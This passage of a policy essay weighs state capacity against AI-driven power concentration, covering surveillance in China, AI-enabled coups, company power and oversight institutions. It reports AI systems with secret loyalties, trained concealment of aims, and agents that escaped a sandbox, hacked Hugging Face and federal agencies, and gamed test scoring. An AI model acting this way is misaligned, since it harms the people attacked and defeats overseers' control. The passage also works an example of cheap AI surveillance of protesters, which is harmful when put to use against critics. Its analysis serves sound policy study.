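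It helps to distinguish force from administration, because a better bureaucracy seems to make people physically safer under most governments, while a better army does so only where leaders would lose something by killing civilians. But the two are hard to separate in practice. Hanson and Sigman found that they usually rise together, and a strong bureaucracy helps pay for an army. Writers also use the same terms differently. Wang uses "coercive capacity" to mean a government's authority to direct companies and agencies, which has little to do with soldiers or prisons.

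Surveillance fits the distinction between administrative and coercive capacity even less well. The Golden Shield relied on identity numbers, addresses and household records, which any competent administration keeps. A government needs much the same records to pay pensions. Connecting these records to a police blacklist turns administrative capacity into coercive capacity without any new soldiers, and the country's scores for its army and bureaucracy might not change.

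### Problems of cause and measurement

Wars and crises can distort these comparisons between countries. A civil war ruins tax collection and also leads to atrocities, so weak states would have bad records even if weakness caused none of the abuse. Repression can also start a revolt that weakens the state. Chae tried to limit this problem by comparing killings with the previous year's military capacity. That rules out the simplest kind of reverse causation, but a conflict that lasts for decades can affect both years. None of these studies uses an outside source of variation to separate cause from effect, as *AI-tocracy* does with the weather.

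*External threats, capacity, and repression*, which covers developing countries from 1980 to 2016, found that foreign threats increase repression directly but also reduce it indirectly, by leading governments to build capacity. If the same applies to AI, a government that feels it is in a race might become more repressive out of fear even as its police become more disciplined. This is a reason to treat rivalry and capacity as separate causes, although they often appear together.

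Some measures of state capacity also partly measure abuse. Englehart counts corruption and a lack of law and order as signs of a weak state, but a policeman who tortures people for money is an example of both, as well as of abuse. This overlap explains some of the correlation between weak states and abuse. Tax revenue doesn't have this problem, and lower revenue was also associated with more abuse.

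The measures of abuse leave out surveillance almost completely. Hill (2013) observes in *The Concept of Personal Integrity Rights In Empirical Research* that most studies comparing human rights across countries look at violations of personal integrity. Researchers agree on which acts count as violations, he notes, but rarely define the right itself. One common index adds up disappearances, killings, torture and political imprisonment. A government that frightens people into silence by reading their messages might need few of these acts, and would score well. Strong states may also be better at hiding their abuses. Xu notes that dictators have reason to keep most arrests quiet, because publicity would reveal how many people oppose them.

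The Chinese studies have better evidence about causes but cover a single country with a strong state and no free national elections, so they can't show whether the same cameras would have the same effect in India or France. The comparisons between countries cover more states but have weaker evidence about causes, and most of their data end before 2012, when few governments had any AI to use. The two sets of results are compatible, because stronger states can have fewer brutal policemen on average even if a strong dictatorship uses a new technology to find and jail its critics.

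### Surveillance with far fewer people

Mass surveillance used to require large numbers of human watchers, as it did for East Germany's secret police, the Stasi. Xu argues that such networks damage social trust and economic growth, and that the watchers may become a threat to the dictator. Digital systems avoid many of these problems.

The evidence so far shows that surveillance technology reduces the need for some police jobs but does not replace the police. Beraja and colleagues found that local forces hired fewer officers in the year after they bought AI, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks rather than on patrol. Xu found that security budgets rose under an earlier system, the Golden Shield. The two results are compatible, because the Golden Shield identified people for the police to stop, but officers still had to stop them. *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, by Deng, Demes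 and Chen, also describes a system that relies on people in grassroots organisations as well as on digital technology.

More capable AI could remove much of the remaining work. Suppose 100 people are organising protests in a county of 500,000, the average size in Xu's study. A program that is right 99% of the time will flag 99 of the organisers and about 5,000 innocent people. If an officer needs a day to check each name, that is a year's work for about 20 officers. If a second AI system, also right 99% of the time, first reads the flagged people's messages, about 98 organisers and 50 innocent people remain, and one officer can check them all in seven months. Apart from the county's size, these numbers are invented, and the two systems would probably share some mistakes. But this kind of checking has limited mass surveillance, and language models are good at it.

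Cheaper surveillance would also change the choice that Xu describes, because a dictator who can find opponents at almost no cost has less reason to keep the rest of the population satisfied. Citizens might resist surveillance, but they may not notice it. Guo and Kostka point out in *Knowing Is Disturbing* that governments largely conceal digital control from the public, and that propaganda makes it seem normal. In *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, Chen and Zhan (2025) argue that people's reactions depend on how intrusive a measure is and whether they realise that the state means to control them. Software that reads messages is intrusive, but people can overlook it much more easily than an informer in the next flat.

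AI could also weaken the main reason for thinking that strong states are safer, which in Englehart's account is that they can control their agents. An AI system doesn't take bribes or settle personal scores, so it might reduce the abuses that nobody ordered. But it also might not warn a friend or lose a file on purpose, as a reluctant clerk can. That obedience would be a gain under a government that mostly wants to protect people, but it could remove part of what protects critics from a government that wants to jail them.

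Nobody has yet measured these effects with the AI systems of 2026. The Chinese results suggest that police with better AI will probably suppress more protest where the government wants them to, but we can't tell from those results how much more, or whether people will adapt. The results also give a funder little reason to fear AI in hospitals or schools, as long as the police can't get the records. Restricting what a dictator's police can buy, and which databases they can connect, would protect his opponents more directly than keeping his whole civil service weak.

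## Whether capable states make seizures of power easier

A ruler who has identified every critic still needs people to arrest them, and AI could replace those who might refuse. Stead and Hobbs point out in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that AI could also replace the ruling coalition of generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, any of whom might lead a challenge to the ruler.

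A ruler's dependence on other people mattered in South Korea in December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Its members voted within hours to overturn the decree. Various commanders refused orders during the crisis, which Forethought thinks probably prevented something much worse. The legislators' vote was also an obstacle, but they could hardly have held it if soldiers had cleared the building first. South Korea's wealth, modern army and competent administration did not stop the president from trying, but he had to work through officers who could decide for themselves whether to obey.

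### How AI could replace accomplices

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, take over a country, including an established democracy. They mean AI that beats the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and attacking computer systems, and that can control robots well enough to replace soldiers.

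- **Loyalty to a leader.** Institutions could openly build AI systems that obey whoever is in charge. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, and so has a respectable reason to ask that military AI follow his orders. In one of their scenarios, a government under threat from a rival hurries to buy robot soldiers that must obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody settles which comes first. Nobody needs to be planning a coup at that point for the robots to make one possible later.
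- **Hidden loyalty.** An AI system could appear to serve an institution while working for someone else, as a spy does. Researchers have already trained models to conceal their aims, though in 2025 this deception was still basic and easy to discover. It could become much harder to find once AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, because fewer people would see how anyone had trained them.
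- **Exclusive access.** If everybody had equally good AI, rival groups could keep one another in check. But developers will probably restrict the most dangerous abilities, and executives or senior officials may exempt themselves from the restrictions. A few people could then have far better strategic and technical help than anyone who might oppose them.

Each factor makes the others worse. For example, a leader with exclusive access to the best AI could use it to plant hidden loyalties that nobody else could detect.

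Davidson and colleagues think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects are the most likely to attempt such a coup. A president is best placed to demand that AI systems be openly loyal, and a company executive is best placed to make them secretly loyal.

All of this depends on AI far more capable than what existed when they wrote, and the two kinds of loyalty matter mostly if governments and armies use AI widely. The Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* reports that by April 2026 about half of the US government's roughly 3,600 reported uses of AI were in operation or on trial. That count is of little use for judging the risk of coups, because it doesn't show how many of these systems do work that an official might once have refused to do.

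Armies are also slow to buy new technology. Hadshar accepted this in an interview with 80,000 Hours but did not find it reassuring. An army that hardly uses AI for years learns little about how to vet it, and may then adopt it in a rush when a rival does, much as Vaintrob feared for civilian agencies. A usurper also would not need to automate the whole army, since some past coups succeeded with a few battalions because the rest of the army did not intervene.

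Plotters might also hesitate to trust an AI system that could turn on them. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* lists this among the reasons power may stay spread out. But this risk would deter only plotters who knew about it, and a system that hid its real aims might help a coup succeed and then take power itself.

### What the state's existing capacity adds

Someone who seizes power in a weak state may control little outside the capital. A usurper in a strong state also takes over what Mann called infrastructural power, the state's ability to carry out its decisions throughout its territory. State capacity therefore makes a seizure of power more valuable to the usurper and more dangerous to everyone else, even if it doesn't make one more likely.

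Capacity can also help an elected leader remove checks on his power, which political scientists call backsliding. Davidson and colleagues name "increased state capacity" as one way AI could make this easier. Governments often lack the staff to use their legal powers fully. A tax authority that can examine only a few complicated returns a year might use AI to examine every donor to an opposition party, without any change in the law.

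A capable government could also merge all frontier AI development into one national project. This might reduce racing between companies and make the models harder to steal. But it would leave no independent developer able to check the project's systems for hidden loyalties, and the armed forces would depend on a single supplier. Davidson and colleagues therefore advise against merging unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. A weak government couldn't organise such a project, but it would also struggle to inspect the AI it bought.

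### Whether a strong army endangers its own government

Political scientists have long worried that an army strong enough to protect a government is also strong enough to overthrow it, a problem they call the guardianship dilemma. On this reasoning, every increase in military capacity makes a coup more likely. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev 2015) identifies a flaw in this argument, which is that a general who overthrows the ruler still has to face the ruler's enemies.

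In their model, a ruler gives a general an army of strength $x$, which combines the general's competence with the army's resources. The ruler's own guards have a strength of 1, and the government faces an outside threat of strength $T$, which could be a foreign army or a rebellion. A coup succeeds with probability $x/(x+1)$, and the army defeats the threat with probability $x/(x+T)$. If the threat wins, the general gets nothing. If he survives it, he gets 1 as the new ruler or a smaller benefit $b$ as a loyal general. Attempting a coup costs him $c$. He stays loyal if

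$$b\,\frac{x}{x+T} \;\ge\; \frac{x}{x+1}\cdot\frac{x}{x+T} - c$$

A larger threat shrinks the rewards of both loyalty and rebellion, but the cost of a coup stays the same, so rebellion becomes a worse bet. McMahon and Slantchev illustrate the model with $b$ at 0.25 and $c$ at 0.30, which gives these results:

| Strength of the army | Strength of the threat | Value of loyalty | Value of a coup | The general's choice |
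|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.26 | Coup |
| 2 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.14 | Loyalty |
| 4 | 4 | 0.13 | 0.10 | Loyalty |
| 4 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.34 | Coup |

If the ruler could trust the general, she would want an army of 3 against the small threat and 4 against the large one. An army of 4 will stay loyal when the threat is large, but she must keep the army to about 2 when the threat is small to prevent a coup. That lowers its chance of defeating the small threat from 75% to 67%. As long as she knows how big the threat is, she can always choose an army that will stay loyal.

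In the model, coups become possible again when the general knows more about the threat than the ruler does. If the ruler builds an army for a large threat that turns out to be small, the general has both the means and the motive to overthrow her, as in the last row of the table. If she prepares for a small threat, he stays loyal, but the army may lose if the threat is large. McMahon and Slantchev conclude that the risk of a coup comes from uncertainty about threats rather than from their size. A government with good civilian intelligence should therefore be safer from its own generals. This is a benefit of state capacity, although in the race models, knowing more about a rival can also make a race more dangerous.

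They also doubt that rulers protect themselves by appointing incompetent officers. An incompetent general wastes resources, so in their model the ruler does better to hire the best one available and give him a smaller army. They found that after the Iran–Iraq War, Saddam Hussein kept 11 of the 27 members of his high command in the same posts and promoted eight. This is only one country, but it suggests that a dictator who damages his civilian institutions may still want good generals.

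The model doesn't include AI, but it can illustrate why AI might matter. Suppose a general with robot soldiers has fewer people to win over, so the cost of a coup falls from 0.30 to 0.10. With an army of 4 and a threat of 4, a coup is now worth 0.30 to him and loyalty is still worth only 0.13, so the large threat no longer keeps him loyal. The model also treats the ruler only as a possible victim, so it can't be used to predict when a president will use the army to dissolve the legislature, which is one of the main dangers Davidson and colleagues describe.

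Soldiers can also bring down a ruler by refusing to put down an uprising. In *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, Paine (2022) argues that dictators fear competent armies mainly because such armies often survive a change of regime intact, and so have little reason to save the ruler. He expects a competent army to stay loyal only against radical movements that threaten the whole elite. Loyal AI forces would remove this check because they would have no future of their own to protect under the next government.

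### What the record of coups shows

Davidson and colleagues report more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but very few attempts in mature democracies. McMahon and Slantchev review research linking coups to bad economic conditions and to governments that people consider illegitimate. The research also finds fewer coups during wars and international crises, which fits their model because a war leaves little doubt that the threat is serious.

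Jonathan Powell found that better-funded armies attempted fewer coups, and that their attempts were no more likely to succeed. McMahon and Slantchev, who discuss his study, point out that military budgets pay for both wages and pensions, which give soldiers a reason to be content, and weapons and training, which could help them seize power. Spending on robots would provide the means for a coup without making anyone more content.

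The record as a whole suggests that rich, well-established states are safer from coups. Such states also tend to be democratic, so the record doesn't show how much of their safety comes from capable administration rather than from wealth or democracy. Davidson and colleagues think mature democracies are safe because their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. If that is the reason, we can learn little from the record about the risk of a coup in a country that has replaced most of its soldiers with machines.

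Human soldiers are not a dependable safeguard either, since they carried out the coups in that record. A robot army that reliably refused illegal orders could be safer than a human one, so the risk depends heavily on who writes its rules and who checks that it follows them.

### Safeguards, and who could enforce them

Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to train their systems to follow the law, audit them for hidden loyalties, and protect them from tampering, even by senior executives. They want governments to buy military AI from several independent developers and ensure that no single person commands enough of it to stage a coup. More tentatively, they suggest that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, so that only human soldiers could deal with a domestic revolt.

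"Follow the law" is a difficult instruction for a military AI to apply in a constitutional crisis, when officials disagree about what the law is. A committee could settle such questions for the AI, but if every military system obeyed it, the committee could seize power. Supreme courts can't do this today, because soldiers would probably ignore a court that declared itself the government. Davidson and colleagues offer no full solution, but recommend testing AI systems on a very large number of disputed and even absurd cases before anyone relies on them.

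A leader who wants to seize power could also try to remove the safeguards. Davidson and colleagues reply that a government can't change its contracts with AI companies on its own, and that other powerful people would resist losing their share of control. They also expect many usurpers to be opportunists who would try only if they had an easy chance. Their reply is plausible for someone who drifts into a power grab, but much less so for a president who has planned one and has a loyal majority in the legislature.

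Enforcement therefore depends on institutions that the leader doesn't control. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, expect AI to strengthen the US president at the expense of Congress and the courts unless someone takes steps to prevent it. The president directs a single chain of command, whereas members of Congress have to agree with one another before they can act. The executive branch also has far more tasks to automate. O'Keefe and his co-authors don't think a more effective president is bad in itself. But besides the loss of officials who might refuse an unlawful order, they point to other checks that could weaken:

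- The public learned of the torture at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, and of the secret history of the Vietnam War known as the Pentagon Papers, because insiders spoke up. Governments will design their AI systems to keep secrets.
- Judges can stop an unlawful policy while officials are still carrying it out. An AI system might finish before a court could hear the case.
- A victim can usually find out whether a person works for the government. It may be much harder to trace an online attack to a government AI system.

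The institutions that oversee the executive need more capacity to deal with these problems. Forethought suggests giving the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, more ability to examine AI in national security work. It also suggests reviving Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, requiring agencies to keep detailed logs of how they use AI, and letting whistleblowers in secret programmes talk to Congress. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether engineers could build government AI that automatically obeys court orders or reports abuses to Congress.

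The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) has also proposed requiring the executive branch to get approval from Congress before it deploys AI systems. LawAI reasons that Congress can't foresee every design choice and write a rule for it in advance, but that it would be unwise to trust the executive to make all those choices alone. The requirement would let legislators block a system before it is put into use. They would need technical staff to use this power well, and without them they would probably either approve everything or delay useful systems for no good reason.

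AI could make the auditors' job easier in one respect because, as Forethought notes, AI systems produce written reasoning and records that other AI systems can search. Suppose an agency makes a million decisions a year and its auditors can read 10,000 of the files, or 1%. If AI lets the agency make ten million decisions and the auditors still work by hand, they will see only 0.1%. If the agency makes the same gain but its auditors have good AI tools and full access to the logs, they might be able to check every decision.

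For a funder, then, a programme to make "the government" 10% more capable is too vague. Most of the gain would probably go to the executive, because it has most of the staff and work. Davidson and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive. Extra oversight can also shift the danger from one group to another. 80,000 Hours warns that more government control over AI companies might make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so.

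Congress won't necessarily use the expertise it has. O'Keefe and colleagues observe that members tend to act for their party rather than defend the powers of Congress. Forethought is more hopeful about periods when the president's opponents control Congress, because those opponents have a reason to look for abuses. When one party controls both Congress and the presidency, even a well-equipped committee may choose not to look.

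### Losing power gradually

Power could also become concentrated without a coup or any obvious breach of the law. Hadshar described to 80,000 Hours a United States that still holds elections, but in which party insiders choose the candidates with the help of biased AI. Hardly anyone has a job, so the candidates compete to offer the most generous state payments. A small group decides foreign policy and investment and influences what people believe, and voters may not object because they are getting richer.

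Hadshar's interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, found it hard to believe that people would give up political rights their ancestors had spent decades winning. Hadshar agreed that a country like the United States probably wouldn't take away the vote. She expects people to lose influence because governments will no longer need their work. Today, even a selfish government has a reason to keep workers healthy and productive, but people who live on state payments would have no work to withhold, however generous the payments were.

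Hadshar compares this to the resource curse, the tendency of states that live on oil or diamonds to neglect or exploit their people. In her rough figures, oil supplies about 30% of government revenue in Norway, 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. Of these, only Norway is a democracy. One explanation is that Norway already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil. Another is that it depends on oil much less than the others. There are too few countries in the comparison to tell which is right. The first explanation would be encouraging for established democracies, but the second would not, because she expects nearly all revenue to come from AI eventually.

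This makes one common measure of state capacity, the ability to raise revenue, misleading. A government that collects huge sums from a few AI companies would score well partly because it had escaped a check on its power, since it would have less need to bargain with its citizens than a government that depends on millions of taxpayers.

80,000 Hours uses an invented scenario to describe how officials might also lose control. The US government puts a council of officials and company executives in charge of AI development, and the council comes to rely on one company's AI for advice. When the president tries to stop that company from merging with a rival, the council's economic models predict disaster, and he backs down. Nobody disobeys an order, but the elected government's formal authority over the council means little because it can no longer judge the advice it receives.

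Extreme concentration of power is not inevitable. Progress in AI might slow down, competition might keep good systems cheap and widely available, and voters, journalists and politicians with something to lose might resist. 80,000 Hours considers such concentration far from certain, but likely enough to rank among the world's most pressing problems. Few people have studied it, and the case for concern rests on reasoning about incentives rather than measurements of how much influence people have lost.

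### Whether slow government protects anyone

Bureaucratic slowness may restrain rulers, but it also delays pensions, medicines and safety inspections. Lewis (2026) argues in *AI in government* that rigid hierarchies and excessive risk management keep AI from improving public services. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) recommends both preventing extreme concentration of power and removing bureaucratic obstacles to the use of advanced AI in government. These aims can conflict, because some of those obstacles may also prevent a leader from taking total control.

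Administrative delay is a crude safeguard against seizures of power. An outdated computer system slows down a vaccination campaign as much as it slows down compiling a list of people to arrest, and a determined ruler can get around it by creating a new agency or declaring an emergency. Officials who refuse orders can be a much more selective check. The South Korean commanders could reject an order they thought wrong and still carry out their ordinary duties the next day. Governments could automate much of their work and keep this kind of check if people, or AI systems that answer to several institutions, could still refuse the most dangerous orders.

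O'Keefe and colleagues leave open which kinds of friction are essential to liberty, and the answer probably depends on the task. A president staging a coup could benefit a lot from faster deployment of troops inside the country, but little from faster pension payments. Forethought accepts that some safeguards will slow the adoption of AI and that a democracy also has to survive foreign competition, so it prefers rules that give useful protection with little loss of capability. One such rule would require several officials to approve the use of autonomous weapons inside the country, which need not delay the army's response to a foreign attack.

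## Whether weak states leave power dispersed or in companies' hands

Slow procedures and reluctant officials can restrain a government, but they don't restrain the companies that build AI. Anyone who opposes strengthening states should therefore say who will hold power instead. A weak state may be worth its drawbacks if power stays spread among many people and organisations, but if power goes to one or two companies with unelected leaders, keeping the state weak only changes who can dominate everyone else.

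Companies have ruled territory before. Singh and Reuel give the example of the British East India Company, which by the 19th century had its own army and system of government and collected taxes. The British state was able to take over the company's territories in 1858 because it was still much stronger than the company.

### How a company could overpower states

Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, describes how an AI company might become stronger than any state. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Her argument has four steps:

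1. People come to need AI to protect themselves from AI. Software developers already use it to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them, and police, auditors and armies may soon depend on it too.
2. AI speeds up AI research so much that a lead of a few months turns into a huge gap in ability.
3. No other system can defend against the leading company's AI, so people have to rely on the company's own product to protect them from the company.
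4. The company gains power over the state. If it sells its AI to the government but has trained it to obey the chief executive, the government is full of double agents. If it keeps the AI to itself, it could develop weapons that threaten even the US military.

The second step matters most. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for the past couple of years. If AI made research 20 times faster (an illustrative figure), a three-month lead would amount to five years of progress at the present pace. Cotra thinks there is a good chance of something like this, but it depends on how quickly progress accelerates. Forethought's rough note *AGI and World Government* raises the similar possibility that the first project to build AGI becomes a de facto world government. It also lists an outcome in which bottlenecks slow progress and competitors soon catch up.

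Keeping several companies about equally capable would prevent one from dominating. But Cotra points out that a tighter race leaves less time for safety, and that a government would struggle to keep the companies level. She is more interested in requiring companies to let anyone buy any model they use internally. They would also have to guard against secret tampering with their models and train them to obey the law, as Davidson and colleagues recommend.

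Inspectors from outside the company would have to check that it follows both rules, and they would need to know which models are running inside it and how its staff train them. A government without such inspectors couldn't enforce either rule, even if it passed both.

The first rule also has a drawback, which is that criminals could also buy a model powerful enough to threaten an army. A company could avoid selling such a model by not using it either, but that works only if inspectors would notice secret use.

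A reader of Cotra's essay thought it much more likely that the government would partly or fully nationalise the companies. The executive branch might then decide what frontier AI systems value and when to release them. That would shift the danger from companies to officials, which 80,000 Hours warned about.

### Two arguments about ownership

In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer argues against nationalisation of every kind, both "hard" (outright government ownership) and "soft" (equity stakes or profit-sharing). Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the government own half of each large AI company, and officials in the Trump administration have reportedly held early talks with companies about acquiring shares or sharing profits.

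Thierer's main objection to the government owning part of the AI industry is that nobody knows in advance which ideas will work. Competition between companies shows which ones do, whereas under government ownership officials would choose the firms and technical approaches. He also thinks the history of state control over communications technology shows that such control can endanger free speech. He would deal with AI's harms through broad taxes or rules that apply to everyone.

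This argument is strong while several companies are competing. It is weaker if one company pulls as far ahead as Cotra fears, because leaving that company alone would not preserve competition. Thierer's alternatives also need a fairly capable state to collect the taxes and enforce the rules.

Writing from the left, Ackerman argues in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the public should take the companies without paying their owners. He sees this as a question of sovereignty, because a handful of owners control what he calls a weapon of mass destruction. France paid owners huge sums when it nationalised industries in the 1980s, and he doesn't want to repeat that. He proposes using the Defense Production Act, which lets the US president direct private industry for national defence.

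Ackerman draws much of his evidence from the industry. One Anthropic researcher puts the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade above 10%. Anthropic has also backed a draft bill that would let regulators block a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. A threshold for blocking a release doesn't make smaller harms legal, so Ackerman is unfair to read the bill as permission for anything smaller. He has a better point that outsiders can't tell whether the companies' warnings are sincere or meant to impress investors. Inspection could settle some of that without changing who owns the companies.

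The bigger problem with seizing AI companies is who would run them afterwards. The Defense Production Act gives its powers to the president, so using it to seize the companies would put frontier AI under the executive branch. Ackerman worries that the industry is embedding itself in the security services, and seizing the companies could complete that process unless Congress wrote very different rules.

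### One government-led project or several companies

A government could also combine the companies' work into one project. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Davidson and Hadshar compare this with leaving several projects in place:

| Issue | Why one project might be safer | Why it might not be |
|---|---|---|
| Racing among Western companies | No rival companies would remain | Regulation could slow several companies, and rivals have reasons to scrutinise one another's safety |
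| Racing with China | Pooling chips could widen the US lead and leave time for caution | China might pool its own chips, and American leaders might find it politically harder to slow down |
| Theft of models | Thieves would have fewer systems to attack, and the government could provide its best security | A bigger prize would attract more serious attacks |
| Power concentration | Rules could limit the project's powers and make it share its technology | Officials could abandon those rules later |

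They conclude that a single project would probably be worse because it would concentrate power, but they are very uncertain. A company facing competitors has to sell good products or lose customers. A single project would share its best AI only if its policy was to do so, and they have seen no convincing plan for keeping the project within its limits once it is extremely powerful.

They would change their minds if, for example, only a single project could protect its models from theft, or if regulation couldn't slow a race between companies. Their conclusion also depends on how likely AI is to escape human control. They put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, and someone who thinks it is much higher might accept more concentrated power in return for less racing.

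Davidson and Hadshar don't think a single project is inevitable, even if training becomes very expensive. If training costs $100 billion and the market brings in $250 billion, two companies could each spend that much, split the revenue and make $25 billion in profit. To stop the leader from pulling too far ahead, a government could make it sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, or sell rivals the weights of somewhat weaker ones.

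But they note that a good outcome under either arrangement depends on the US government running one project well or regulating several well. Keeping the government incompetent would therefore make competition between companies more dangerous too.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking anyone. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in their isolated test environment and got onto the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 700 agents joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored.

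Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without help, days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own test, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. This is some evidence that defence can work without a strong state. But Hugging Face is a technology company with its own security staff, and a school or small hospital might not have noticed the intrusion.

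California already had a frontier AI law, in force since January, that requires the largest developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. But the law covers only incidents that kill or injure people or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, so it did not require OpenAI to report the attack. Legislators had softened the bill to overcome industry opposition, so the gap came more from a political choice than from an inability to write a stricter law.

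OpenAI invited Cotra and two other researchers to conduct the main outside investigation. They worked at the company for six days in total and read material from more than a thousand agent runs. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They did not examine earlier incidents during training, a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, or the company's plans to fix the problem.

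Wijk and colleagues stand by their findings and say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They also admit that, while drafting and editing, they considered whether their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. An investigator with legal powers would have less reason to worry about this. The US National Transportation Safety Board, for example, can investigate a plane crash without an invitation from the airline.

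Public authorities mostly acted later. In August Alabama opened an investigation, as Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reported, and a coalition of states wrote to OpenAI demanding answers. In September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also targeted federal agencies, accessing data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and trying to hack an Education Department website, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*. Existing US law may not settle whether anyone could hold the company liable, according to Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*.

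A better-equipped regulator might not have prevented the attack, since OpenAI itself failed to notice it in time. But OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety concerns months earlier, according to a New York Times report cited in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). A regulator that heard such concerns could have demanded better isolation before the next test. The power to demand this would reduce risk without giving officials much say over what companies build. It would still matter which agency kept the agents' records, because they describe new ways to break into computers that an intelligence service could use.

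### California's lawsuit

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), he alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. If that is right, an official investigation uncovered far more incidents than OpenAI had disclosed voluntarily.

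OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet ruled on Bonta's claims.

The fines he seeks are small for a company of this size. He wants $2,500 for each violation by either defendant, the company or the foundation linked to it. If the court found a million violations by each, the fines would total $5 billion, less than 0.4% of the roughly $1.4 trillion valuation at which OpenAI was reportedly trying to raise money, according to Basu.

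Bonta's more important request is for court orders that would make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. A judge would probably need experts to explain what safe testing involves and to check that OpenAI complies, so more technical staff would help the state. Hiring them would give Bonta little extra power, because he would still have to persuade a court and OpenAI could appeal. A vindictive attorney general could bring a weak case to punish a company, but would face the same obstacles.

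### The White House Accord

The federal government chose to rely on companies' promises. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord with President Trump, who called it "morally binding". The White House announced no means of enforcing it. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the companies agreed to monitor their models' abilities and alignment, give oversight staff enough authority to prevent hacking, and accept review by outside evaluators and an independent board committee.

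In December the companies, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI, agreed to dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

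The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline. Each company will also hire its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to please the company.

Trump told reporters that the models are very complex and very hard for anyone to come in and examine. That is partly a problem of state capacity, which more engineers in government could reduce. But Trump also opposes federal legislation on AI, and Congress hasn't agreed on any. Hanson and Sigman's warning about confusing a political choice with a lack of ability applies here, because a government that was 10% more capable might still have asked only for promises.

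The Accord could still lead to something stronger, since it refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. A future regulator could build on the audits if Amodei is right, but if the administration treats them as a substitute for regulation, the companies will mostly be supervising themselves.

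Giving the government more power to check the audits would reduce risk, but it could move some control to the intelligence services. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the task force that agreed on the deadlines. Inspectors who answered to him would learn which models are unsafe and which would be most useful for spying.

### When governments and companies share an interest

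All these arrangements work better if the government and the companies are independent enough to check each other. A government equity stake would weaken that independence. If the government owned half of a company worth $1.4 trillion, a safety rule that cut the company's value by 10% would cost the public $70 billion. The government already has a smaller interest of this kind because it taxes profits. A stake could also bring voting rights, which cautious officials could use to slow the company down. But they would have to explain the loss to taxpayers, and the government would be both a voting shareholder in the company and its regulator.

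Contracts and favours can have a similar effect. Singh and Reuel argue that states and AI companies are often partners rather than opponents. Governments can protect favoured companies from competition law and give them priority for chips and electricity, and companies can provide surveillance and weapons in return. A state can cut off a company's electricity or computing power, but it will be reluctant to do so if it relies on that company. The defence department's dispute with Anthropic suggests that a supplier can refuse some demands but will face consequences. A government rushing to adopt AI in a crisis would have even less time to negotiate safeguards.

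Early access to new models is harder to judge, since it can help both safety testers and spies. Trump's June 2026 order on such access also told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to work with companies on finding and fixing software flaws, CGTN (2026) reported. This work could protect hospitals and banks before criminals get similar tools. But companies take part in it voluntarily, so the agencies have a reason to stay on good terms with them. The NSA also spies on foreign governments, so it may prefer to leave some flaws unfixed.

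## Whether capacity for restraint can be built without capacity for rivalry

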